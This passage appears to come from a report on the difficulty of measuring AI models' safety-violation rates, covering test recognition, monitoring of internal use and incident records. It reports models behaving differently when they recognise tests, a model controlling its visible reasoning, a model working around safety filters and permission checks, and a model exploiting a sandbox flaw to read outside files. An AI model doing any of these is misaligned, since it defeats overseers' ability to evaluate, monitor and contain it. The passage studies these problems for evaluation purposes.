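If a model never commits violations on prompts it recognizes as tests, a measured rate of 3% would imply a true rate of 5.3% if it recognizes 43% of the prompts, and 60% if it recognizes 95%. Anthropic's 43% comes from audits, not lists of harmful requests, so it cannot be used to correct a benchmark score. Blunt, one-line requests for dangerous help could be easier or harder to recognize as tests than the audits were.

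Counting how often a model mentions being tested is less reliable. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, such remarks were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and a change in the wording of refusals than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

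An experiment on the model's internal activations could measure the effect of test recognition more directly. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has looked for unspoken signs of test recognition and studied what happens when it suppresses them. This method keeps the prompt the same, but suppressing one internal signal could also disturb other behavior. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that test recognition may be more common than it believes.

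### Data from real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but they rarely contain the numbers needed to calculate a violation rate. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to complete a user's task. Most completions probably gave the model no reason to do this, and the figure does not include the number that did. If the model met such an obstacle once in every 1,000 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean that it worked around one obstacle in ten. The figure also excludes anything the monitoring missed, and it covers the model's own conduct, not its answers to harmful requests.

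The number of customer requests blocked by safety filters would not measure the violation rate either. It would include harmless requests blocked by mistake, some of which Anthropic expects from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, and leave out harmful answers that got past the filters. The number could fall because fewer people asked for dangerous help, because the filters made fewer mistakes, or because they missed more harmful requests.

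Incident records have a similar gap. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. One incident shows that the behavior is possible, but estimating its frequency would require the number of comparable test runs. Developers' misuse reports have the same limitation if they count only the cases investigators found, because the number of undetected attempts is unknown.

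Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on real ChatGPT prompts, which give a more realistic picture of how people phrase sensitive requests. But the researchers selected prompts related to safety, so the results do not measure how often violations occur across all use. Anthropic's election test has the same problem. Its prompts follow patterns from real use, but Anthropic chose to include 300 harmful and 300 harmless ones.

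A random sample of all conversations would solve this, but it would have to be very large. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful request, a developer would need to examine about 300,000 conversations to find 300 such requests, and as many again for the comparison model.
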